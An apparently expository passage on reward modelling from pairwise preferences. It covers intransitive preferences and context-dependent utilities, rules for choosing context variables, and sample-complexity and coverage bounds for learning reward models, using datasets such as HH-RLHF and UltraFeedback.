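For the three players who each beat the next 90% of the time, the favorite in each pairing gets a utility of 1.10 and the other player gets −1.10. These utilities fit the three percentages perfectly but add no information to them.

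Redescribing the options, as in Maurice's defence, gets the same result more economically. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. We can split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". Utilities of 2.2 for the first version of A, 0 for B, −2.2 for C and −4.4 for the second version of A then reproduce all three probabilities.

A single split is enough because it turns the triangle into a chain, which has no cycle to check. With $n$ responses, $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ well-chosen splits remove every cycle, so five responses take six splits. This number equals the degrees of freedom in the test of the plain Bradley-Terry model. An analyst who splits a response should therefore count the split as an extra parameter and expect a better fit even if the distinction means nothing.

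The votes also don't determine which response to split. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, invents a second traveller, Mauricette, who has the same cycle as Maurice for a different reason. She loves skiing and likes Rome even more, but going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. For her, the trip to Rome is what differs between comparisons. Splitting any one of home, Rome or mountaineering would fit either traveller's choices equally well.

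### One comparison per context

Few analysts would deliberately include the pair in the context, but ordinary preference data can have nearly the same effect. If every prompt is different and comes with one pair of responses, the prompt identifies the pair.

Suppose there are $N$ such comparisons with one vote each, and the utility can be any function of prompt and response. Give every winner a utility of $m/2$ and every loser $-m/2$. The log-likelihood is

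$$-N \log(1 + e^{-m}),$$

which approaches zero, the highest possible value, as $m$ grows. If someone reversed every vote in the dataset, reversing the signs would fit just as well.

So these data never test transitivity, and any prediction about a new prompt comes from the assumed similarity between contexts.

A similarity assumption can make a cycle informative again. Suppose people see three wordings of one question. They prefer A to B 90% of the time under wording $x_1$, B to C 90% of the time under $x_2$, and C to A 90% of the time under $x_3$. Assume that rewording changes the log-odds of any pair by at most $\delta$. Under $x_1$ alone, the log-odds around the triangle must sum to zero. Replacing two of them by their values under the other wordings adds at most $\delta$ each, so

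$$L_{AB}(x_1) + L_{BC}(x_2) + L_{CA}(x_3) \le 2\delta.$$

The left side is 6.6, so $\delta$ must be at least 3.3. The pattern that fits with the least variation between contexts has each preference at 90% under one wording and 25% under the other two. Three rewordings are unlikely to change preferences that much, but the contexts could if they are a child, a novice and an expert. The votes therefore rule out a context-dependent utility only if we also assume a limit on how much it can vary between contexts. When a reward model fits badly, either the utility model or the assumed limit could be wrong.

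### Tversky's gambles

If people rarely have cyclic preferences, it matters less how easily cycles can be explained away. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce them in the laboratory. He supposed that people, like the reader who overlooks a single error, ignore a small difference on one attribute and decide by another, but stop ignoring the difference once it gets large. This rule is called a **lexicographic semiorder**.

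Tversky made five gambles. Gamble a offered a 7 in 24 chance of \$5.00, and each later gamble raised the chance by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, ending with e, an 11 in 24 chance of \$4.00. A spinner showed the chances without numbers, so small differences were hard to see. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, kept the eight whose choices showed signs of a cycle, and had each judge every pair 20 times over five weeks.

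One participant preferred a to b 75% of the time, b to c 85%, c to d 80% and d to e 85%, but preferred a to e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them by more than chance would explain. One participant described the rule almost exactly, saying that he went by the prize when the chances of winning were close and by the chances of winning when they were far apart, but when asked, he said he didn't think this could lead to a cycle.

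A second experiment, on choosing college applicants, gave similar results. Among 15 students selected from 36, 30.7% of triples were intransitive, compared with 19.9% expected from transitive preferences with noise and 30.2% from the semiorder.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) say in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because his analysis did not allow each participant a different true order. Another possibility is that people had a consistent order on every trial but changed it between trials. In that case, for any three gambles A, B and C, the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A can't sum to more than 2, the same limit as for a mixture of consistent contexts. Tversky's published figures cover 80 triples, ten for each person. Two people reached the largest sum, 2.35. That is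 about 2.4 standard errors above the limit if the trials were independent, but it is also the largest of 80 sums. The data suggest cycles within a person but don't firmly rule out changes of mind between trials.

Later work hasn't settled the matter. Ranyard and Taylor review six replications of the gambling task in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*. They report that the early replications supported Tversky, but more recent research cast doubt on the strength of the evidence.

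Tversky also showed that cycles can arise even when people ignore nothing. In his **additive difference model**, people compare two options attribute by attribute, convert each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and add these up. Here are three answers with scores for three qualities.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 |

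Suppose a reader counts a lead of 1 point as 1 and a lead of 2 points as 3, because large differences impress her disproportionately. A leads B by 2 on accuracy and trails by 1 on each of the other two qualities, so A wins by $3 - 1 - 1 = 1$. B beats C and C beats A in the same way. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this kind of comparison is always transitive only if a lead on each attribute counts in proportion to its size, so that a lead of 2 counts twice as much as a lead of 1.

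This reader is a difficult case for the argument that cycles disappear once context is taken into account. Her goal, attention and rule are the same in all three comparisons, and only the pair changes. An analyst could remove her cycle only by counting the pair itself as part of the context, which would remove any other cycle too.

Tversky doubted that such behaviour was necessarily irrational. Comparing options one attribute at a time saves effort and usually approximates a person's preferences well. It leads to cycles mainly when someone has designed the options to exploit it, as Tversky had done.

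### Which differences justify a new context

The economist Amartya Sen argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that we can judge whether choices are consistent only by referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

Mamou gives a version of Sen's best-known example. A guest picks one of two desserts, and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. Offered both apples, he politely takes the small one. The choices form a cycle, but they make sense to anyone who knows he is being polite.

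In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) reply that the standard theory can handle such norms if it judges choices conditionally on them. For instance, the guest may rank the big apple first, the orange second and the small apple third, and follow a rule against taking the larger of two similar things. The rule excludes the big apple only when the small one is there. Together, this ranking and rule explain all three choices without giving either apple two utilities. The rule also predicts, for example, that he will leave the larger of two slices of cake.

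Sen's point also applies to preference data. Three votes that form a cycle look inconsistent when the options are described as "A, B and C", but we can't tell from the votes whether that is the right description. Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, makes a similar point with a man whose choices among an apple, an orange and a pear form a cycle. Economists could make his preferences transitive by treating "an apple when the alternative is an orange" as a separate option, but Sugden finds this unpersuasive unless something explains why, from the man's own point of view, the value of a fruit depends on what else is on offer.

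In his chapter *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome examined the view that no single preference is irrational, as David Hume held, but that some combinations are. He argued that this view is unstable. If people may redescribe their options freely, every combination becomes consistent, so rationality forbids nothing. To prevent this, one must say which differences a person may care about, and that means calling some single preferences irrational.

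He offered two ways of doing so. The first is to treat outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. The second is to allow any distinction, but require people to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in a way that justifies a preference. In the conditional model, an analyst can likewise leave an irrelevant variable out of $x$, or include it and require that it change no margins. Including it lets the analyst test whether votes depend on the variable when they shouldn't.

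Filipović objects that Broome's test is hard to apply without already knowing the answer. Suppose Maurice would feel silly staying at home to watch a documentary about mountains after turning down a real trip, and that this, rather than cowardice, is his reason. Whether the feeling makes staying at home a different outcome depends on whether staying at home is then worse, which depends on whether he may rationally care about feeling silly. If he may, Herb can ask why he may not rationally care about avoiding match-ups he dislikes.

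The philosopher James Dreier proposed asking Maurice. If staying at home is two different options for him, he should be able to say whether he prefers "home, when the alternative is Rome" to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, since the alternative would then be mountaineering, but he can imagine it. His redescribed preferences imply that he should say yes, so his answer could show that the redescription is wrong. The question asks for a comparison across contexts, like the comparisons that could fix the relative levels of a novice's and an expert's utilities.

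Mamou argues that the test can fail people whose preferences are reasonable and pass people for irrelevant reasons. Mauricette need not prefer home to mountaineering in any version, because Rome is the option that varies for her, yet her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Another traveller could share her reasons but happen to have the preference Dreier's test requires, and so pass because of a preference unrelated to her cycle. Filipović adds that Herb could also pass just by having the required hypothetical preferences. These objections show that the test doesn't settle who is rational. It could still be useful for catching redescriptions that people don't accept on reflection.

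Mamou would instead have a separate theory settle what the description includes. In decision theory, we assume that the description already contains everything relevant to the person, and only then check whether the preferences are transitive. Filipović replies that the match-up is relevant to Herb, so a rule based only on what people find relevant would excuse almost any violation of transitivity. But a rule that overrides what people find relevant needs a justification beyond consistency. He suggests that we stop refining the descriptions and accept that transitivity is required in some domains and not in others.

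This dilemma seems real, and it applies to reward models. If a developer counts every variable that affects votes as context, no vote can contradict the model. Excluding some of those variables means judging which influences on a vote should count.

### Models that include the opposing response

A model can let utilities depend on the pair and still make risky predictions, provided that something restricts how they depend on it. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, assume that people compare two items only on the features that stand out. Each item has a list of known features $\varphi(y)$, and one list of weights $w$ applies to all comparisons. A selection rule picks a set $\tau(y, y')$ of features for each pair, and

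$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k \in \tau(y, y')} w_k\,[\varphi_k(y) - \varphi_k(y')]\Big).$$

Their rule picks the $t$ features on which the two items differ most. If it picks all the features, the model is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with linear utility.

The three answers in the earlier table show how the model produces a cycle. If every weight is 1 and people notice only the largest difference, accuracy decides between A and B, clarity between B and C, and brevity between C and A. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 88% of the time, although all three have the same total score.

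Those three comparisons don't test the model, because each depends on its own weight, so any three probabilities would fit. A fourth answer, D, with scores of 3, 3 and 0, adds three comparisons but no weights. The comparison between D and A depends on clarity, where D leads by 2, the same as B's lead over C. Under the model, D must therefore beat A exactly as often as B beats C. The comparison between D and B depends on accuracy, where the lead is 3, so the log-odds for D against B must be 1.5 times those of A over B.

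The fixed selection rule makes this possible. If the analyst could choose the features for each pair after seeing the votes, they could explain any result in which the winner was better on at least one feature. Bower and Balzano prove that the weights are identifiable if and only if the selected feature differences, taken over all pairs, span the feature space. The data therefore can't determine the weight of a feature that the rule never selects, even if that feature would matter to someone ranking all the items together.

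They tested the model on judgments of how compact US voting districts look, using 5,150 comparisons of 94 pairs. Of the 48 triples they could check, 17 violated strong stochastic transitivity and none violated the weak form, so strengths of preference were distorted but there were no cycles. On six of seven test sets, the model's ranking agreed better than the ordinary model's with people's rankings of larger sets of districts. On comparisons of shoes, the two models did about equally well.

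A later comparison was less favourable. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model of Preferential Choice*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024) fitted several models to four sets of human choices. The table gives the negative log-likelihoods, where lower is better. The last column shows Tomlinson and Benson's linear context logit, in which the weights shift with the average features of the available options.

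| Choices between | Options at a time | Bradley-Terry | Salient features | Linear context logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 3 | 573 | 573 | 553 |
| Voting districts | 2 | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,305 |
| Cars | 6 | 7,414 | 7,416 | 7,290 |
| Rental properties | 3 | 103,669 | 103,711 | 100,683 |

The salient-feature model never did better than plain Bradley-Terry, even on districts. The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because they used different district features and one measured agreement between rankings while the other measured fit to choices. But the results here support a rule learned from the data, not the rule that people use only the most distinctive features.

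What that rule learned is less clear. For two options, the linear context logit uses the weights $w + A\,\frac{\varphi + \varphi'}{2}$, where $\varphi$ and $\varphi'$ are the options' features and $A$ is a matrix of learned numbers. Write $A$ as a symmetric part $S$ plus an antisymmetric part $K$, which changes sign when its rows and columns swap. Multiplying out gives the log-odds

$$w \cdot (\varphi - \varphi') + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\varphi^{\top} S \varphi - \varphi'^{\top} S \varphi'\big) + \varphi^{\top} K \varphi'.$$

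The first two terms are a difference of ordinary utilities, one of them curved. Only the last term depends on the pair in a way that no utility can represent. The better fit on districts could therefore come partly or wholly from the curved utility rather than from context. Comparing the model with a Bradley-Terry model that includes squares and products of the features would show how much the last term adds.

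Two other models don't need features. The first, from Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims (2016), gives each item two lists of numbers, a "blade" for attack and a "chest" for defence. The log-odds of $a$ over $b$ are the dot product of $a$'s blade and $b$'s chest, minus the dot product of $b$'s blade and $a$'s chest, and may also include an ordinary utility difference. The model can represent a cycle of players who each beat the next. The length of the lists limits which tables of log-odds it can reproduce, but once they have half as many entries as there are items, it can reproduce any table. With 50 items and lists of two entries, the model has 200 blade and chest numbers for 1,225 pairs, so it still has to predict most of the table from the rest.

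Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019) extend the idea to larger menus. In their context-dependent model, every other item on the menu raises or lowers an item's utility by an amount that depends only on those two items. If people only ever choose between two items, the model can fit any choice probabilities, since each pair has its own adjustments. The model becomes restrictive on menus of three or more, where an item's total adjustment must be the sum of its pairwise adjustments. Four items can form eleven menus with 17 free choice probabilities, but the model has at most 12 free parameters. A version with fewer parameters builds the adjustments from low-dimensional vectors, which also restricts choices between two items.

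As Bower and Balzano point out, Seshadri and colleagues' model can't predict choices involving a new item, because it doesn't use item features. That makes it poorly suited to free-form text, where almost every response is new.

### Rules for admitting a variable

Anyone who trains a conditional reward model must decide which variables belong in $x$. Several rules are plausible, but each handles some cases badly.

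One rule counts as context only what was settled before the judge saw the options. This includes the judge's expertise and purpose but not the options themselves. However, an option sometimes changes what the judge knows. Suppose one answer recommends a medicine and another warns that it is dangerous with alcohol. The judge may learn only from the warning that the first answer leaves out something important. An analyst can partly fix this by telling every judge about the danger in advance. The rule also admits too much. Sugden describes an experiment in which people first considered a payment based on the digits of their social security number, then said how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those with numbers above the median asked for 60% more. The rule would count the digits as context because they were settled long before the choice, even though they are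 no reason to value quiet differently.

Another rule is that the variable must be able to keep the same value while people compare all three pairs, because only then can the votes test transitivity. "Volkswagen is on offer" fails because it is true of two of Herb's three comparisons but can't be true when he compares Fiat with Renault. A prompt that appears only once passes, since the developer could collect more responses to it. The rule works badly for states that change as people compare. A novice who has read three pairs of explanations of why the sky is blue may no longer be a novice. Different novices could judge the different pairs, but then the test depends on the novices being alike.

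A developer might also admit any variable that improves prediction on new data. This rule guards against meaningless splits, which improve prediction only on the data used to choose them. It doesn't separate reasons from other influences, though. Screen order predicts votes, and so would the social security digits. Such variables belong outside the utility, as the position bias $b(x)$ does. The rule can also lead a developer to reject a variable that matters a lot to a few people. Suppose most readers prefer one answer 80% of the time, while one reader in a thousand has a medical condition and prefers that answer only 10% of the time. Recording the condition improves the average prediction by less than 0.002 bits per vote, which a developer could easily overlook.

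Tversky's gamblers are a hard case for anyone who combines these rules. Whether two gambles' chances of winning are close or far apart is a useful variable because, with one threshold, it predicts choices between gambles that nobody has tried. But it describes the pair, so it isn't settled before the options appear, and if the threshold is narrow enough, any three gambles that are all close together are nearly identical. A model can include the variable as an explicit rule of comparison, as Bower and Balzano do with salience, without calling it context.

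Under the remaining rule, a variable counts as context if people endorse its influence when they reflect on it. Maurice would, but people who learned that their social security number had moved their price presumably would not. Reflection doesn't always give one answer, though. When Tversky showed a student his own cycle in the applicant experiment, the student said he must have made a mistake, but when Tversky explained the semiorder that produced it, the same student called it a reasonable way to choose. Most participants said that people are and should be transitive, which counts against admitting the variable, but they said so without seeing how much effort a transitive rule would take.

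Sugden doubts that people always have a settled view. He reports that people who face the same choice twice within a few minutes choose differently about a quarter of the time. He also notes that someone may buy a cold drink only because of where the shop displayed it, yet he still values being able to satisfy such a desire. If he is right, a preference can matter to someone who would not defend its cause, so requiring people to endorse the cause is too strict a test of which preferences a system should respect.

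## Learning when almost every context is new

After deciding what belongs in $x$, a developer still has to estimate the utility $r(x, y)$ from votes. In most preference datasets, nearly every prompt is different and comes with one pair of responses and one vote. A reward model trained on such data must score responses to prompts that nobody has voted on.

### The counting problem

Ranking $N$ fixed items from random comparisons takes on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that needs about that many comparisons on average even when every answer is correct. They say the best known method for noisy votes needs on the order of $N \log^3 N$, but Fang and colleagues report proofs that order $N \log N$ is enough. With far fewer random pairs, some items would probably never be compared.

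A typical preference dataset has only $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses. HH-RLHF, for example, has 160,000 comparisons of 320,000 responses, with each response in only one comparison. Linking that many responses through random pairs would take about $\tfrac12 N \log N$, or 2 million, comparisons. By the same formula, linking the 53 language models in one Chatbot Arena dataset would take about 105 comparisons, and the dataset has 136,000. Schools that rank essays by comparing them in pairs also have many more comparisons per item than HH-RLHF. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, cite evidence that about ten comparisons per essay usually give a reliable scale.

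The conditional model doesn't require a full ranking, because it never compares responses to different prompts. With two responses per prompt, it has only one margin to estimate for each prompt, but even that takes more than one vote. For two closely matched responses, $k$ votes give the margin a standard error of about $2/\sqrt{k}$, so a standard error of 0.5 takes 16 votes. At 16 votes per prompt, HH-RLHF would need 2.6 million votes, and these still wouldn't predict the preference for a new prompt.

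A useful reward model therefore has to share information between prompts. Fang and colleagues point out that prompts split the comparisons into disconnected groups. A model that gave every response its own free utility could not be estimated from such data, but one function that scores all the responses can still be learned. Sports analysts do something similar when they predict a new team's strength from its players or its funding. Prompt-to-Leaderboard does too, since votes on one prompt change its predictions for similar prompts. The number of votes needed depends on the kind of function the developer assumes.

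### Linear utilities

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a guarantee for the linear utility $r(x, y) = w \cdot \varphi(x, y)$ with $d$ known features. For a language model, the features usually come from the network with its last layer removed. Let $m_i$ be the true margin of the $i$-th compared pair, and $\hat m_i$ its margin under the maximum likelihood fit to $n$ votes. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

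$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat m_i - m_i)^2} \;\le\; \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a constant. Halving the error takes four times as many votes, and doubling the number of features takes about twice as many. The number of distinct prompts doesn't appear, so it does no harm in itself that each prompt occurs only once.

The number $\gamma$ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest utility the model allows. It is 0.197 if utilities lie between −1 and 1, but 0.018 if they lie between −4 and 4, which raises the number of votes in the bound about 124-fold. When two responses are very unequal, nearly every vote goes the same way, so the exact margin is hard to estimate. The bound covers the worst case, and most pairs will be closer than the limit.

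The guarantee covers only the pairs in the data. For a new pair whose features differ by $z$, the error is at most the same bound multiplied by

$$\sqrt{z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^\top,$$

where $z_i$ is the feature difference of the $i$-th compared pair. This factor measures **coverage**, meaning how well the data represent the kind of difference that now matters.

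Suppose 99% of the compared pairs differ only in length, by one point, and the other 1% differ only in accuracy, also by one point. The factor is then about 1 for a new pair that differs only in length by one point, and 10 for a new pair that differs only in accuracy by one point. An equally good guarantee for the second pair therefore requires about 100 times as many votes. If no pair in the data differed in accuracy, the votes would provide no information about the weight of accuracy.

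Only differences need coverage, since a feature with the same value for both responses cancels from their margin.

Poor coverage does the most harm when a developer picks the response with the highest estimated utility. Suppose a response has a utility 1 lower than the best response, has a feature that no other response shares, and appears in only one comparison, against the best response. It wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it wins, the fitted model gives it as high a utility as the model allows, and the developer picks it. More votes between other responses would not correct the error. Zhu and colleagues prove that in one case with only four responses, picking the apparent best loses at least 0.1 in utility on average, however many votes there are.

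They recommend pessimism instead. The developer finds all the weights that are reasonably compatible with the votes, scores each way of choosing responses by its lowest average utility under any of those weights, and picks the way with the highest score. In the four-response case, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With adequate coverage, no method can improve on the pessimistic rate by more than a constant factor. The exact calculation is hard for a neural network, but the usual penalty for moving away from the starting language model has a similar effect, since it favours responses like those in the data.

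### Neural networks on embeddings

A linear utility may be too simple even if the features are good. Sun and colleagues analyse a neural network that takes an embedding of the prompt and response, a list of $d$ numbers, and returns a utility. They measure error by the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, with a cap so that a single overconfident prediction can't make it infinite. Apart from constants, logarithms and the depth of the network, their bound is proportional to

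$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta + d}}.$$

Here $\beta$ measures the smoothness of the true utility, roughly how many derivatives it has. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is higher when fewer pairs in the data have a nearly certain winner.

| $\alpha$ | Smoothness $\beta$ | Dimensions $d$ | Exponent | Data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 1/6 | 64 times as much |
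| 1 | 2 | 10 | 2/7 | 11 times as much |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1/2 | 4 times as much |
| 0 | 2 | 4,096 | 1/2049 | about $10^{617}$ times as much |

For a linear utility, halving the squared error takes only twice as much data. The neural bound is much weaker because it allows for any smooth function. To learn an arbitrary function near some point, the developer needs votes on nearby examples, and halving the distance between examples in $d$ dimensions takes $2^d$ times as many votes.

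The bound is almost useless for embeddings with thousands of dimensions, which language models commonly use. In the last row of the table, a million times as much data would lower it by only 0.7%, even ignoring the logarithms. Real reward models learn from far fewer votes than the bound suggests, so the preferences must be much simpler than arbitrary smooth functions of 4,096 numbers. Zhu and colleagues say that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie on a surface of much lower dimension. That would explain why reward models can learn from so few votes, but Sun and colleagues' theorem doesn't account for it.

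The theorem does show one benefit of the Bradley-Terry form. The same network scores each response separately, so the rate depends on the $d$ dimensions of one embedding. A network that took both embeddings as input and predicted the vote directly would have $2d$ inputs. If the earlier theory were applied to such a network, halving the bound in the first row of the table would take 2,048 times as much data instead of 64 times.

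A developer may care more about choosing good responses than about accurate probabilities. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) bound the regret, which is the average utility lost by picking the response the network scores highest instead of the best one. With smoothness 2 and 10 dimensions, halving their bound takes about 2 million ($2^{21}$) times as much data if the best response may be only slightly better than the others. If the best response is nearly always clearly better, the factor approaches 128 ($2^7$).

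This result is compatible with Sun and colleagues' recommendation to compare responses that are fairly close in utility, because the two concern different goals. Votes on lopsided pairs give little information about the size of the margin, so they are poor for estimating utilities. But a clear winner makes it easier to choose the best response, because a moderate error in the estimated utilities won't change which response ranks first.

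Luo and colleagues tested how unclear preferences affect regret in simulations with two possible responses, ten context features and 16,384 training comparisons. In 10% to 80% of the comparisons, they replaced the true preference probability with one between 40% and 60%. As they replaced more, regret increased and varied more from run to run. Their theory assumes that the same set of responses is available in every context, with enough comparisons linking them. This suits a leaderboard of language models better than free-form text, where the responses are new as well as the prompts.

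### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues bound the accuracy of a learned utility, meaning the share of test pairs it puts in the right order. The bound applies to any bounded class of utility functions that contains the true one. The learned utility orders a pair correctly as long as the error in the pair's margin is smaller than the true margin, so accuracy depends on how large the true margins are and how well the data determine them.

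Their measure of the second is the **connectivity** of the training data. Take any two utility functions $f$ and $g$ in the class and calculate

$$\frac{\text{average squared difference between their margins on the training pairs}}{\text{average variance of } f - g \text{ among the test responses within a context}}.$$

Connectivity, written $\lambda$, is the smallest value this ratio can take. If it is near zero, some pair of functions almost agree on the training comparisons but disagree on the test comparisons, and the votes give little evidence about which is right.

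In the sky example, suppose the utility has one weight on technicality for novices and another for experts, and the test contains equal numbers of each. Then $\lambda$ is eight times the smaller group's share of the training votes. It is 4 if half the votes come from experts, 0.08 if 1% do, and zero if none do. With no expert votes, a utility under which experts prefer plain answers fits the votes exactly as well as one under which they prefer technical answers.

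Pukdee and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the test margins is at most a constant times $K/\lambda$. The term $K$ depends on the complexity of the class and typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. For a linear utility, $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, so it is a worst-case version of Zhu and colleagues' coverage. For a table of fixed items, $\lambda$ measures how strongly the comparisons link the items, and it is zero if the items fall into groups with no comparisons between them.

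The step from margins to accuracy is short. Let $M$ be the mean squared error of the test margins. A pair whose true margin is at least $k$ can be in the wrong order only if the error is also at least $k$, and this happens for at most a share $M/k^2$ of the pairs. For any $k$, therefore,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; (\text{share of test pairs with margins of at least } k) - \frac{M}{k^2}.$$

Suppose that 95% of test pairs have margins of at least 0.5 and 80% have margins of at least 1. If $M$ is 0.02, setting $k = 0.5$ guarantees an accuracy of 87%. If $M$ is 0.1, $k = 0.5$ guarantees only 55%, while $k = 1$ guarantees 70%.

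The researchers tested both factors on artificial data. First they replaced a known utility with one that kept the order of responses but spread them evenly, which increased the smallest margins. Accuracy rose, mostly when there were few votes. They then kept the utility fixed and changed which losing responses appeared in the data. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. A worst-case measure would be expected to behave this way, because the two functions that the data can't separate may both be far from the truth. Choosing responses to increase connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

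They also compared four real preference datasets by training a linear utility on 10,000 pairs from each, using embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four utilities on UltraFeedback, with new labels from an existing reward model.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity ($\times 10^{-4}$) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
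| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

UltraFeedback did best, with larger margins than SHP but lower connectivity to the test data. SHP had the highest connectivity and beat HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which had larger margins but low connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the poor results of these two datasets to domain mismatch, since both emphasise safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions.

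The results fit the theory, but they cover only four datasets. The UltraFeedback model also had the advantage of being tested in its own domain, which alone might explain why it came first. HH-RLHF had almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and slightly larger margins, yet scored a little lower. The table also shows the trained models' margins, whereas the theorem concerns the true utility. With about 4,000 weights and 10,000 votes, a linear model can fit many votes by making its margins large, so a large learned margin may not mean that the true margin is large.

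### More contexts or more votes per context?

A developer who can pay for 1,000 votes could collect one vote on each of 1,000 prompts, or ten votes on each of 100. Suppose the aim is to learn how much citing a source raises an answer's utility on average. The true effect varies from prompt to prompt with variance $\tau^2$, and a single vote adds noise with variance $v$, which is about 4 on the log-odds scale for evenly matched responses. With $m$ prompts and $k$ votes on each, the variance of the estimated average is roughly

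$$\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{v}{mk}.$$

The first term falls only as the number of prompts rises, while the second depends only on the total number of votes. If $\tau^2$ is 1, the standard error is 0.07 with 1,000 prompts and 0.12 with 100. One vote per prompt is therefore the best use of a fixed number of votes here.

The answer changes if new contexts are expensive. If each new prompt costs $c$ times as much as a vote, the best number of votes per prompt is about

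$$k = \sqrt{\frac{v\,c}{\tau^2}}.$$

With the same variances, this gives two votes per prompt if a prompt costs as much as a vote, and four if it costs four times as much. Ordinary chatbot questions are cheap to collect, but a doctor may take an hour to write a realistic medical case, so it makes sense to collect several votes on each case.

A third option is to have people rank more responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and developers often train on these pairs as if they were separate votes. Zhu and colleagues prove that this works, but that fitting the probability of the whole ranking is more efficient with large amounts of data. The six pairs carry less information than six independent votes because they must be consistent with one another. Four responses have 24 possible rankings, so a ranking conveys at most 4.6 bits, compared with up to 6 bits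 from six votes. In the bound for training on pairs, $n$ is the number of rankings, so the extra pairs improve the guarantee only through better coverage.

Adding contexts can also achieve very little if the comparisons are poor. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a small starting set barely improved a reward model. With curated pairs, performance rose steadily, with the largest gains in the second of two curation stages. Fewer than 20 trained annotators worked for about nine months, at \$0.10 to \$0.70 per pair. At their reported pace, they labelled roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs. But curation can change both the labels and the selection of pairs, so this result doesn't show that the money should go to repeated votes.

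Label errors do less damage when each item appears in many comparisons. In simulations by Jayasinghe and colleagues that ranked fixed items with moderate noise, replacing 30% of the outcomes with coin tosses had little effect on the ranking. When each prompt has only one vote, errors can average out only across prompts, through the function that all prompts share.

The training method also affects accuracy. Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry reward models with classifiers that predict whether a single response won, using simulated annotators who got between 5% and 38% of 40,000 comparisons wrong. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but they lost more accuracy than the classifiers at higher error rates. With moderately skilled annotators, the classifiers did better at every number of comparisons tested, from 5,000 to 40,000.

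The number of votes available can also change which pairs are worth comparing. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that one sampling method gave better rankings than random pairs when votes were almost unlimited, while a different method gave more varied and informative comparisons when votes were scarce.

Repeated votes also provide information that new contexts can't, such as the strength of a particular preference. Kaufmann and colleagues note that if each pair has one vote, a reward model can learn strength only by generalising between comparisons. Knowing the strength can help predict preferences between options nobody has compared. If people strongly prefer A to C but only slightly prefer A to B, they probably prefer B to C.

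Kaufmann and colleagues therefore also apply their response-time method to agreement between annotators, using larger margins for comparisons with more agreement. For a comparison without such information, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry training, so a developer can collect repeated votes on some pairs and single votes on the rest.

A few votes give only a rough measure of how strong a preference is. Four people all agree 12.5% of the time when the responses are evenly matched and 29% of the time, only 2.3 times as often, when 73% of people prefer one of them. A developer who treated every unanimous pair as a clear case would therefore make many mistakes.

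Across a whole dataset, however, two votes per pair are enough to bound the accuracy that any reward model can reach. If $p$ is the probability that a judge prefers the first option in a pair, two independent judges agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, and the best possible prediction is right with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. If judges agree on 65% of pairs, as in some of the datasets mentioned earlier, the best attainable accuracy is between 65% and 77%. A developer whose reward model scores 75% on such votes can tell that little improvement is possible without more information about the judges. With one vote per pair, the developer couldn't rule out that judges nearly always agree and the reward model is mediocre.

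Repeated votes in one context also help distinguish indecision from lasting disagreement. Testing transitivity requires votes on at least three pairs in the same context.

### When a learned utility fails in new contexts

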